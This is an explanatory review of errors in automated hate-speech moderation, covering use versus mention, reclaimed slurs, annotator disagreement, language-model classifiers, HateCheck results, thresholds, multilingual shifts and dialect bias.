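Philosophers of language distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who writes that Jews are born greedy uses that claim, while someone who writes that the charge goes back to medieval stereotypes mentions it to reject it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could make this distinction in counterspeech (replies that oppose harmful posts). These replies often repeat words from the posts they oppose. Across 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and replies, the longest sequence shared by both texts averaged 3.4 words.

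GPT-4, one of the best models at the time, mistook mention of a hateful claim for use of it in 20% of the replies to hate speech, and use for mention in 4% of the hateful statements. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo made these errors at rates of 7% and 20%, respectively. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. Most of them were avoidable, because the rest of the reply usually shows that its writer rejects the claim. But people online often leave out quotation marks, and someone who posts only a slogan could mean it or be repeating it in disgust.

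Reclaimed slurs are words that members of a group have taken over from the people who insulted them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) chose 100 posts for each of three slurs, against Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women, and recruited 21 annotators from those groups. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, supposing first that the author belonged to the group and then that the author didn't. For the slurs against Black and LGBTQIA+ people, they tended to want fewer of the same posts reported when they supposed the author was a member.

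The scoring service Perspective took only the text as input, so it gave each post one score. For the slur against Black people, the average gap between that score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported was 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was Black. The scores therefore fitted the judgments about outsiders far better than those about Black authors, and no single score could have fitted both. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, so it can't show how common such posts are. It does show that some exist, and the argument about identical inputs requires only that.

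The surrounding conversation can also decide the label. "Exactly right" is harmless under a recipe and endorses violence under a call to attack a mosque. Meanings also vary by place and change over time. Some of Chance and colleagues' annotators pointed out that the slur against gay people is also British and Australian slang for a cigarette. When an ordinary word becomes a coded insult, a classifier trained on older posts will miss the new use until its developers retrain it. Even then, while both meanings are in use, a short post may not show which one its author meant.

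### Does hate speech depend on intent?

Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) argue in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content on social media* that intent is the main reason automated moderation produces both errors. Under most platform policies and legal definitions, they say, whether content is abusive depends on a person's state of mind, usually the speaker's. Software can't reliably determine that state of mind from the speaker's words. If both claims are true, a classifier that receives only text will flag some innocent posts and miss some malicious ones, however well it handles language.

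The platform rules they quote, as they stood in May 2024, only partly support the claim about policies. TikTok's rule covered content that "intends to or does attack" a group, so an attack broke the rule even if its author meant no harm. Twitter's wording about intentional promotion of hatred defined "hateful entities", not hateful posts. Instagram's rule did depend on purpose, since it allowed people to share hate speech to challenge it or raise awareness. But it asked them to express that intent clearly, so a moderator could look for a stated purpose instead of guessing.

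Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some approaches judge observable harm instead of intent. Moderators using such an approach wouldn't have to work out what the author was thinking, but they would still need to know who was likely to read the post and how those readers would take it, which the text often doesn't show either.

The claim about software also needs qualification. In one of the examples, a classifier called ToxicBERT labelled "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat. Most readers would recognise the exaggeration without knowing anything about the speaker, so the mistake reflects a weak model more than a lack of evidence. People can't observe intentions directly either, so they infer them. Wang and colleagues note that in contract law, a signature counts as evidence that someone meant to make an agreement. Both Oversight Board cases in the first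 section included good evidence of intent, from the artist's stated purpose in one and the Polish user's profile in the other.

Researchers have often left out evidence about intent, context and the user. Of the 42 data sets on abusive content that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 20 mentioned intent in the instructions to annotators and 15 gave annotators some context, such as the surrounding conversation. Of 168 papers on detection methods, only 16 used information about the user. Some of the overlap between hateful and harmless posts therefore comes from what developers choose to give the classifier, and they could reduce it by including more of this evidence.

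A narrower version of the argument seems right. If the author's purpose decides whether a post breaks a rule, and neither the post nor its context reveals that purpose, then posts that look identical to a classifier can deserve different labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that platforms ask users about their purpose when they post. That would help with honest users, but if the answer affected whether a post stayed up, people posting hate speech would have a reason to claim they were raising awareness.

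### How much do people agree?

The labels come from people, who often disagree. This calls into question the assumption made so far that each post has a correct label, even if the classifier lacks the information to find it.

Raw agreement can look impressive when hate speech is rare. If two annotators each flagged a random 10% of posts, they would still agree on 82% of them, mostly because both passed the same ones. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments* (2021) gives the formula as

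α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. If the two annotators agreed on 92% of posts, D_o would be 8%, D_e would be 18% and alpha would be about 0.56. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Fleiss' kappa applies the same kind of correction when every post has the same number of labels.

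Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, measured annotators' agreement on toxicity, a broader category than hate speech that includes rude and insulting comments. They used a common scale that describes agreement values from 0.21 to 0.40 as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, and above 0.80 as almost perfect. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, also measured agreement on toxicity, using Reddit comments in six languages that annotators read within their threads.

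| What people judged | Annotators | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments, 2017 | Crowd workers | α = 0.14 | Dutta and colleagues |
| Toxicity of 50 comments | Six people with at least five years' experience of subjective labelling | α = 0.27 | Dutta and colleagues |
| Toxicity of the same 50 comments | Four people with one year's experience | α = 0.40 | Dutta and colleagues |
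| Toxicity of Reddit comments | Three fluent speakers per language | κ = 0.32 to 0.60, average 0.42 | Schouten and colleagues |
| Posts containing slurs, average over seven questions | Members of the targeted groups | α = 0.06 to 0.21 | Chance and colleagues |

All of these figures are below 0.61, where the scale's "substantial" range begins. The group with more experience agreed less, although 50 comments are too few to draw a firm conclusion. The figures aren't closely comparable, because the studies used different questions and samples. Dutta and colleagues, for example, chose some comments to cover different levels of disagreement.

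Low agreement among annotators is a reasonable rule of thumb for how far a classifier's performance will be limited, but it does not set a strict limit. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) describes the reliability of human labels as an upper bound on a classifier's expected performance. However, a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, so a classifier could match the majority more often than a typical annotator does.

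Ushio and colleagues examine how to estimate the Bayes error from human labels. The simplest method averages the share of annotators in the minority across all items. This estimate tends to be too low when there are few annotators. For a post that each annotator has a 60% chance of calling hateful, the true value is 0.40, but the estimate from three annotators averages 0.24 because they sometimes all agree by chance.

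The estimate can also be too high if the annotators had worse information than the test labels were based on. For one well-known set of small photographs, the Bayes error estimated from human labels was higher than an image classifier's error rate, which should be impossible. The annotators had judged shrunken images, while the test labels effectively came from the full-size ones. Something similar could happen if annotators judged posts without their threads and a platform's classifier received the whole thread.

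### Mistakes, vague rules and moral disagreement

The implications of low agreement among annotators depend on its cause. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) separates disagreement that shrinks when annotators get more time, context or expertise from disagreement that persists because their beliefs differ. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) contrasts toxic comments with a photograph of a kayak that a well-known image collection labels as a dolphin. Everyone can see that the kayak label is wrong, but there is often no comparable way to show that a toxicity label is wrong.

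Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, tried to separate annotators' slips from their settled opinions. In their collection of 1.8 million comments, annotators had sometimes labelled the same comment twice. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability *f*, independently each time, two of their labels for the same comment will differ with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*). In one group of closely contested comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which implies that about 18% of their labels were slips. The average across the collection was about 12%.

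Gordon and colleagues removed the estimated slips from annotators' labels, then scored a hypothetical "oracle" that always gives the majority's label. The oracle scores perfectly on a standard test, which treats the majority label as ground truth. Measured against individual annotators' settled opinions, it had a precision of 77% and a recall of 49%. That means 23% of the opinions about the comments it flagged were "not toxic", and about half of all "toxic" opinions were about comments it passed.

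Estimating the slips another way raised the oracle's recall to 62%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The effect is still much larger than for tasks with clearer answers. The oracle agreed with 91% of opinions about what a photograph showed and 99.7% of opinions about which meaning of a word a sentence used. Newer models don't change the result, because the oracle already gives the most popular answer to every question.

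Vague rules cause disagreement even among careful annotators. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) points out that definitions of hate speech vary between research projects, legal frameworks and platform policies, so annotators often rely on their own understanding. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) identifies the boundary between hostility to a group and criticism of a policy as a difficult one. A post that demands an end to immigration from a particular country could fall on either side, depending on how the rule defines an attack.

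More detailed rules can settle particular cases, but they don't always produce much more agreement. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to make their labels more consistent. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that experts may reach different judgements even in criminal law, where definitions are most exact. It regards borderline cases as inevitable but stresses that there are also clear cases on which almost everyone agrees. A platform can decide that comparing a group to animals is always hate speech, but it then has to decide what counts as such a comparison.

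People can understand a post in the same way and still have a moral disagreement about how serious it is. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for this kind of disagreement in HateXplain, where three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disputed posts had only "hate speech" and "offensive" votes, so all three annotators objected to the post but disagreed about how bad it was.

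The HateXplain annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 58% had a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.5 between their highlights, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators understood the posts the same way but set different thresholds for hate. That is plausible, though many posts probably contain one obvious slur that even a reader who misunderstood the post would highlight. As they acknowledge, a two-to-one split could still come from one annotator's misreading.

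Annotators sometimes give different answers without really disagreeing. The ToxiREX annotators also described what each toxic comment implied, and Schouten and colleagues reviewed 47 English comments to find out why the descriptions differed. For a comment about the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, one annotator had recorded harm to Muslim Turks and another had recorded bad behaviour by President Erdoğan, but the comment implied both. Annotators had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After Schouten and colleagues corrected errors and accepted compatible readings, agreement was at least 72% on every question.

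This is encouraging for anyone who wants detailed labels, but it doesn't explain the average kappa of 0.42 for toxicity, because Schouten and colleagues reviewed only comments that all the annotators had already agreed were toxic. Their review shows that people often mean compatible things when they explain why a comment is toxic. It doesn't show why they disagree about whether a comment is toxic at all, the judgment that determines whether a classifier's decision counts as a false positive or a false negative.

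### Would more context or a better model remove the errors?

More context can greatly reduce the Bayes error. Suppose a platform learns something about the users who wrote the 100 identical posts that splits the posts into two groups of 50, with 48 hateful posts in one group and 12 in the other. If it flags the first group and passes the second, it makes 2 false positives and 12 false negatives, for a total of 14 errors instead of 40. Extra information can never raise the minimum number of errors, because the platform can ignore it. If both groups had contained 30 hateful posts, the minimum would have stayed at 40.

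Some relevant facts will remain unavailable, though. A new account has no history, and an author may have left no evidence of their purpose. People who post hate speech can also imitate the signals that a platform treats as innocent. Collecting more information about users reduces their privacy, so a platform might reasonably accept some errors that it could technically avoid.

Context also doesn't settle moral disagreement. Chance and colleagues used annotators from the groups targeted by the slurs and told them to assume that each post's author belonged to the same group. Agreement on whether to report a post was still only 0.17 to 0.20 by Krippendorff's alpha, depending on the slur. Recruiting annotators from the affected community therefore doesn't guarantee a single answer.

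A better model can bring a classifier's actual error rate closer to the Bayes error for a given input, but unlike more context, it can't lower that minimum. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) found plenty of room for such improvement in a related task, detecting sexism in 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments, each labelled by three native speakers of the relevant dialect. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, wrongly flagged religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles. Smaller models trained for the task had fairly similar overall scores but tended to miss implicit sexism instead. Giving GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition reduced its overflagging but didn't eliminate it, so at least some of these errors came from the model and its instructions.

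All the models made more errors on comments where the annotators disagreed. Muhumuza and colleagues found the same pattern with three versions of BERT, an older language model. The version trained on majority labels was right on 80% of the posts that annotators agreed about and 58% of the disputed ones. Training on the split votes made almost no difference, and training on each annotator's labels separately widened the gap. Better models may well learn to predict the majority label on disputed posts, but when the vote was two to one, any single label will contradict at least one annotator.

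Developers can therefore reduce errors caused by misread jokes and quotations, outdated vocabulary, careless labels, or missing context that the platform could have supplied. Rule-makers can reduce errors caused by gaps in the rules. A classifier will still misjudge some posts because it lacks the facts needed to judge them correctly. If the standard is what individual people think, it will also be wrong by someone's standard whenever people disagree. None of the studies above measures how common these unavoidable errors are on a real platform, so a platform can't use them to excuse its error rate.

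### What if the rule-maker decides what counts as an error?

A platform could argue that the right standard is its own rules, not individual opinions. A classifier that reproduced the rule-maker's verdicts would then make no errors, even if other people disagreed with them. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) describes a way of collecting labels for each standard. Descriptive annotation surveys what annotators believe, while prescriptive annotation discourages them from using their own beliefs and has them all apply the one set out in the guidelines.

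The prescriptive standard makes sense for a platform enforcing its own rules. Under that standard, a label can be correct even if the annotator thinks the rule is too strict. Moral disagreement therefore no longer counts as error, and the limit implied by Gordon and colleagues' oracle results no longer applies.

Letting a rule-maker define the correct verdict doesn't help when posts that look identical to the classifier need different verdicts. If the rule-maker would remove a slur from an outsider but allow it from a member of the group, a classifier that doesn't know who the author is can't reproduce both verdicts. The rule-maker must also be consistent, and groups of moderators often aren't. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of a popular Reddit community whose expert moderators disagreed on 29% of removed posts. Appointing one final authority would settle those cases, but nobody can ask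 that authority about every post, so the classifier has to predict verdicts that haven't been given. People who think the authority is wrong will still count some of its verdicts as errors, as expert reporters sometimes do when a platform rejects their reports.

A platform could achieve zero errors by adopting a rule that depends only on the classifier's input, such as removing every post that contains a word on a fixed list, because a simple program could apply that rule perfectly. Arhin and colleagues tried a similar rule when they relabelled 100 texts from each of three collections. Under their "strict" reading, certain words made a text offensive regardless of context. Under a "relaxed" reading, annotators considered whether the text could be acceptable in some circumstances, and under another they imagined that a member of the targeted group had written it. The strict labels often differed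 from both the original and the relaxed ones. A platform that adopted the strict rule could truthfully report no errors against its own standard while removing posts by people who quoted an insult to complain about it.

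## How far do large language models reduce the errors?

Older classifiers often reacted to particular words and flagged harmless sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Large language models make far fewer of these mistakes. But they still often mistake offensive posts for hateful ones, and Tonneau and colleagues found that offensive posts were the main reason for low precision on real traffic.

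### From labelled examples to written rules

A conventional classifier learns to recognise hate speech from posts that people have labelled. If a platform changes its rules, it has to label posts again and retrain the classifier. With a language model, the platform can send each post with its policy, including the definition of hate speech, any exceptions and the answers the model may choose from. It can change the rules by editing that text. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes platforms turning to this method as Perspective closes.

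Conventional classifiers also perform poorly on posts and labels from a new source. *To Jev or Not?* measured this in its HateDecide evaluation, published in October 2026, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts. DistilBERT, a small model trained on labelled posts, scored 0.80 to 0.82 on new posts from its training collection. After training on one set of social media comments, it scored only 0.27 on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. A classifier that flagged nothing would have scored 0.24. The collections differ in their writers and annotators as well as their definitions, so a written policy would not necessarily close the whole gap.

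### Verdicts without scores

A language model produces text by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Some moderation systems turn these probabilities into a score. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, takes a policy and a post as input, along with the question of whether the post breaks the policy, and computes the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Other systems return only a verdict. Meta's LlamaGuard 3, for example, returns a safety label and a category of harm.

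A model that returns only a verdict still has an implicit threshold, but the platform can't see or adjust it, so the model is a single point on an ROC plot instead of a curve. HateDecide used two OpenAI models in this way, GPT-5.6 Luna and the more expensive GPT-6 Sol, with the same instructions. On 1,924 posts from HateXplain, Luna had 94% recall and 49% precision, while Sol had 78% recall and 64% precision. Given the number of hateful posts in the test, Luna missed 6% of them and wrongly flagged about 44% of the other posts, while Sol missed 22% and wrongly flagged about 20%. A platform that replaced Luna with Sol would cut its wrong flags by more than half and miss nearly four times as many hateful posts, even if nobody had decided to change its error tolerance.

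The platform could try to shift the balance by rewriting the prompt, but the effect is harder to predict. Lowering a threshold only adds to the posts that are flagged, whereas a new prompt can add some and remove others. When the researchers had Luna and Sol answer several narrow questions instead of one, both models' recall rose and their precision fell on three collections of posts.

A model that returns scores is much easier to adjust. Using 200 labelled posts to choose a new threshold for Laya, a small model of this kind, raised its macro-F1 on HateXplain from 0.733 to 0.795, compared with 0.776 for Sol. The new threshold made almost no difference on two other collections. Scores also let a platform send only the doubtful posts to an expensive model. When Sol classified the 20% of posts for which Laya's scores were least certain, macro-F1 rose by 0.025 to 0.071 on three collections.

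### What HateCheck found in 2021, and what has changed

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* to find out which kinds of posts classifiers get wrong, which a single accuracy figure can't show. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 29 tests, each checking one ability. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" instead of "I hate immigrants".

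Five annotators checked each sentence written for HateCheck. The researchers dropped any sentence on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with others built from the same template, leaving 3,728. They also left out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Errors on HateCheck are therefore mostly clear mistakes, unlike many errors on disputed posts.

They tested Perspective in December 2020, with a threshold of 0.5, and another commercial service, SiftNinja, in January 2021.

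| Type of sentence | Correct label | Perspective correct | SiftNinja correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 100.0% | 4.5% |
| Hate with numbers in place of letters | Hateful | 68.2% | 16.2% |
| Swearing without hate | Not hateful | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Not hateful | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Criticism of hate that quotes it | Not hateful | 15.6% | 79.8% |
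| All hateful sentences | Hateful | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless sentences | Not hateful | 48.2% | 86.6% |

Perspective distinguished hateful swearing from harmless swearing, but it usually misclassified sentences in which "no" or a quotation reversed the meaning. SiftNinja did well on negated hate only because it flagged so little. The two versions of BERT that the researchers trained also misclassified most reclaimed slurs, negated hate and criticism of hate.

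On the same sentences in 2026, GPT-6 Sol had a macro-F1 of 0.976 and GPT-5.6 Luna had 0.974. Perspective's earlier results work out at about 0.70. These scores correspond to roughly 80 mistakes for Sol and 870 for Perspective. About 270 of Perspective's mistakes were with negation and quotation, so Sol must have avoided most of them.

The sentences have been public for years, however, so the newer models may have seen them in training. They also average only about nine words and come without a conversation or an author. Röttger and colleagues caution that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one weakness. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages but left out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages had no direct equivalent. The 2026 results cover only English.

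### Does giving a model the rules help?

HateDecide compared models on HateCheck and three other collections. Dynamic contains texts people wrote to fool classifiers, MHS contains comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, and HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab. Jev and Decider are "decision models", which choose from a list of answers and return a score for each.

| Model | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck | Cost per 1,000 texts |
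|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.897 | 0.682 | 0.776 | 0.976 | $1.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.858 | 0.691 | 0.677 | 0.974 | $0.12 |
| Jev | 0.826 | 0.691 | 0.738 | 0.960 | $0.03 |
| Decider | 0.586 | 0.801 | 0.677 | 0.730 | Ran on the researchers' server |

No model was best on every dataset. Decider was far behind on Dynamic and HateCheck but beat both GPT models by at least 0.11 on MHS. DistilBERT also beat both GPT models on MHS and HateXplain when it had trained on labelled posts from the same dataset. A platform with plenty of posts labelled under its own rules may therefore still do better with the older method of training a classifier on them.

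The differences in cost are larger than most of the differences in accuracy. At HateDecide's prices, checking the 375 million tweets and retweets in Tonneau and colleagues' day of data would cost about $441,000 with Sol and $12,000 with Jev, or about $160 million and $4.5 million a year. Real posts are often longer than HateCheck's sentences, which would raise the cost, but a platform wouldn't need to check each retweet separately.

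The researchers also tested whether models agreed better with a collection's labels if they received its definition of hate speech. In 28 comparisons, covering seven models on four collections, the definition clearly improved agreement in eight, clearly reduced it in eight and had no clear effect in 12. It often changed many decisions even when the overall score hardly moved. For one model on the Dynamic collection, it changed the model's decisions on 21% of the texts, correcting 7% and introducing errors in 14%.

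This is a good reason for a platform to test a new policy prompt before using it, but weaker evidence that language models can't follow rules. The comparison covered Jev and several small models, not the two GPT models. The researchers also paraphrased each collection's documentation to write the definitions, and borrowed another study's definition for HateXplain because its instructions to annotators are unpublished. If annotators hadn't followed the definition closely, a model that followed it perfectly would seem to make more errors.

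### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

*Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) tested models on memes that combine an image with text. It compared GPT-5.1, which received no training examples, with Qwen2.5-VL, a smaller open model trained on labelled memes. The two were about equally accurate but made very different mistakes. The last two rows below apply their error rates to 1,000 memes, 350 of them hateful, the same share as in the study's annotated sample.

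| | GPT-5.1 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 77% |
| False positive rate | 22% | 4% |
| False negative rate | 17% | 58% |
| Harmless memes wrongly flagged | 143 | 26 |
| Hateful memes missed | 60 | 203 |

The accuracy ranking also depends on how common hate speech is. If only 0.29% of memes were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-5.1's accuracy would be 78% and Qwen's 96%, although Qwen would still miss more than half of the hateful memes.

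Herrmann and colleagues then examined whether more detailed labels would change this balance. Three annotators gave 2,030 memes separate labels for incivility (a rude or dismissive tone) and intolerance (content that threatens pluralism, such as prejudice or hateful stereotypes). The two often occurred together, but 13% of the memes were uncivil but not intolerant, and 6% were intolerant in civil language.

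When the researchers trained and tested Qwen on the intolerance labels instead of the original "hateful" ones, its false negative rate fell from 58% to 36% and its false positive rate rose from 4% to 9%. The difference between the two rates narrowed from 54 to 28 percentage points for Qwen and from 74 to 42 for LLaVA, another open model.

Herrmann and colleagues describe this as a more balanced result without a substantial increase in overflagging. That description is hard to accept for a platform where hate speech is rare. Qwen's wrong flags would more than double there, and LLaVA's would increase ninefold, because the share of harmless memes it flagged rose from 1% to 9%. A platform may also have good reasons to prefer one kind of error, so it need not aim for equal error rates. Because the models gave verdicts without scores, it's impossible to tell from the figures how much of the change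 came from distinguishing hateful memes from harmless ones more accurately and how much from a lower threshold for flagging.

The test also changed what counted as an error. Only 35% of the politically intolerant memes were hateful under the original labels, so a model that flagged all of them would be right under the new labels but wrong about most of them under the original ones. Better evidence for the new labels comes from training on both sets together, which raised Qwen's accuracy on the original "hateful" labels from 77% to 82% and LLaVA's from 73% to 76%.

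### The same post in another language

A threshold that suits one language may produce quite different errors in another. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, from June 2026, tested this with mBERT, an older multilingual model that the researchers trained on English examples. Their system allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to human reviewers. They chose these thresholds on English posts to minimise the number needing review, while allowing no more than 5% of hateful posts and flagging no more than 10% of harmless ones.

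The researchers then kept the thresholds fixed and tested 3,017 posts in English, in a mixture of Tamil and English, and in Tamil alone. They used software to produce the new versions and removed those with obvious changes in meaning.

| | English | Tamil-English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| All posts sent to reviewers | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |

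Switching a post from English to Tamil-English changed the system's action about 27% of the time. The system allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" in English but flagged the Tamil-English version. It allowed fewer hateful posts in Tamil-English mainly because it sent more of them to reviewers, whose decisions would determine whether the platform missed fewer.

The researchers also tried sending a post to reviewers whenever its English and mixed versions led to different actions. This reduced wrong flags on the mixed posts from 10.4% to 4.6%, but increased the share needing review from 29.7% to 35.5%.

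The study didn't test a modern language model, which might understand mixed Tamil and English much better than mBERT. The study's rewritten posts may also differ from what people who speak both languages would write. Even so, whichever model it uses, a platform can't assume that a threshold it chose on English posts will keep the same error rates on posts in other languages or in a mix of languages.

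### Are language models better than human reviewers?

Meta has published a comparison of this kind, but readers can learn little from it about hate speech. By June 2026, AI was doing about half of the company's content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). In November, Meta said that in its latest tests, newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

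False positives could have increased despite these averages. Suppose a test contains 280 posts that break the rules. Human reviewers find 230, miss 50 and remove 50 harmless posts. An AI system finds 253, misses 27 and removes 60 harmless posts. The AI system makes 13% fewer mistakes and finds 10% more violations, but it removes 20% more harmless posts.

Meta's statement didn't give separate figures for false positives and false negatives, or any figure for hate speech. When the company announced its plans for the new systems, it named terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams as priorities, according to San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI*. An improvement in detecting scams could raise the average even if hate speech decisions got worse.

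Meta employees gave the *Guardian* a much less favourable account, which Dupré summarises. They said the AI systems had trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts wrongly. They also said users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. The employees described what they had seen and gave no error rates, so their account doesn't disprove Meta's averages, but it suggests that the averages leave out problems that matter for hate speech, where the label often depends on nuance and language.

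### Which errors remain?

The clearest remaining problem is telling offensive posts from hateful ones. When HateDecide asked models to sort HateXplain posts into hateful, offensive and normal, GPT-6 Sol labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hateful. Its macro-F1 for the three categories was 0.604. A much simpler program that learned from the words and letter sequences in 5,000 labelled posts scored 0.639, probably because it could learn how those annotators separated offensive posts from hateful ones. Muhumuza and colleagues found that the annotators themselves often disagreed about this distinction.

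Leaving offensive posts out of the training data only hides the problem. *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection* (Kim, 2025) found that a model trained this way seemed to do well, but its performance collapsed when it was given offensive posts.

Reclaimed slurs also remain difficult for the models tested on them. Chance and Chang compared eight language-model systems with the judgments of people from the targeted groups on 300 posts containing slurs. None agreed reliably with those judgments. Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old, so newer ones may do better. But no model can always label a post correctly from the text alone when the right label depends on who wrote it.

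The progress on negation and quotation is probably real, because Sol outperforms Perspective by so much on HateCheck. The effect of this progress on ordinary traffic, where GPT-5.1 still had very low precision, is much less certain.

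## Do the errors fall equally on different groups?

The errors usually fall unequally, and a platform's overall error rates can hide the difference. Suppose posts in a minority dialect make up 2% of all harmless posts. A classifier could wrongly flag half of them and only 1% of the other harmless posts, and its overall false positive rate would still be about 2%. Finding the problem requires a separate confusion matrix for each group.

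A "group" can mean the people who write posts or the people whom posts are about. A false positive mainly harms the writer, whose post is removed, while a false negative mainly harms the people under attack. Test sets rarely record who wrote a post, so most audits sort posts by the group mentioned. Such an audit may show that a classifier wrongly flags many harmless posts about Muslims, but not how many of those posts Muslims wrote.

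### African American English

The best-known evidence about writers concerns African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on tweets that crowd workers labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They then estimated from the words in each test tweet whether it was in African American or "White-aligned" English, and compared the classifier's errors on the two dialects.

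| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Share of inoffensive tweets wrongly labelled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Share of other tweets wrongly labelled hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |

The classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English, yet it misclassified nearly half of the inoffensive ones as offensive. Most tweets in the collection were labeled offensive, and those in African American English were especially likely to be. A classifier could therefore be right about most tweets in the dialect by nearly always predicting "offensive", while misclassifying many of the few inoffensive ones.

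The large gap was for the offensive language label. For the hate speech label, the classifier made more false positives on White-aligned tweets than on tweets in African American English. A second classifier, trained on another collection, wrongly labelled 26.0% of tweets in African American English as abusive and 1.7% as hateful, compared with 4.5% and 0.8% of White-aligned tweets. The study is therefore strong evidence of a dialect gap in detecting offensive language, but mixed evidence of one in detecting hate speech.

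Part of the problem lay in the labels. When Sap and colleagues asked workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". The share fell to 33.1% when they told workers the tweet's dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The false positive rates in the table are based on the original labels, so they leave out any harmless tweets that workers had wrongly called offensive, and the true gap may be larger.

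Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, describe other studies with similar findings. For *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, and every classifier predicted abuse substantially more often in African American English. Another study found that a widely used scoring service rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a popular open model, toxic-bert, scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic on average as Standard American English. Its scores for "identity hate", the category closest to hate speech, were 8.8 times as high. But average scores don't show how many harmless posts score high enough to be flagged, and none of these studies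 tested today's strongest language models.

### When a group's name counts as evidence of hate

Some groups' names appear so often in hate speech that classifiers learn to treat the names as signs of hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that 85% of the sentences in the HateXplain dataset that contain a neutral term for a marginalised group are labelled as hate speech. A model trained on such data may flag harmless posts that contain the word "gay" and miss attacks that don't name a group.

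Annotators' attitudes may add to the problem. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, had 857 American adults label 56 posts about eight groups. Participants applied the hate speech label about 3% more often for each additional point they gave the targeted group on an eight-point scale of competence. A classifier trained on their labels could therefore miss more hate against groups that people look down on.

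Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services that score text for other companies. Between March and August 2024, they sent the services more than five million queries, using text from four collections. The collections include HateXplain, which contains mostly explicit hate, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which contains many implied stereotypes.

| Service | HateXplain: harmless posts flagged | HateXplain: hateful posts missed | SBIC: harmless posts flagged | SBIC: hateful posts missed |
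|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
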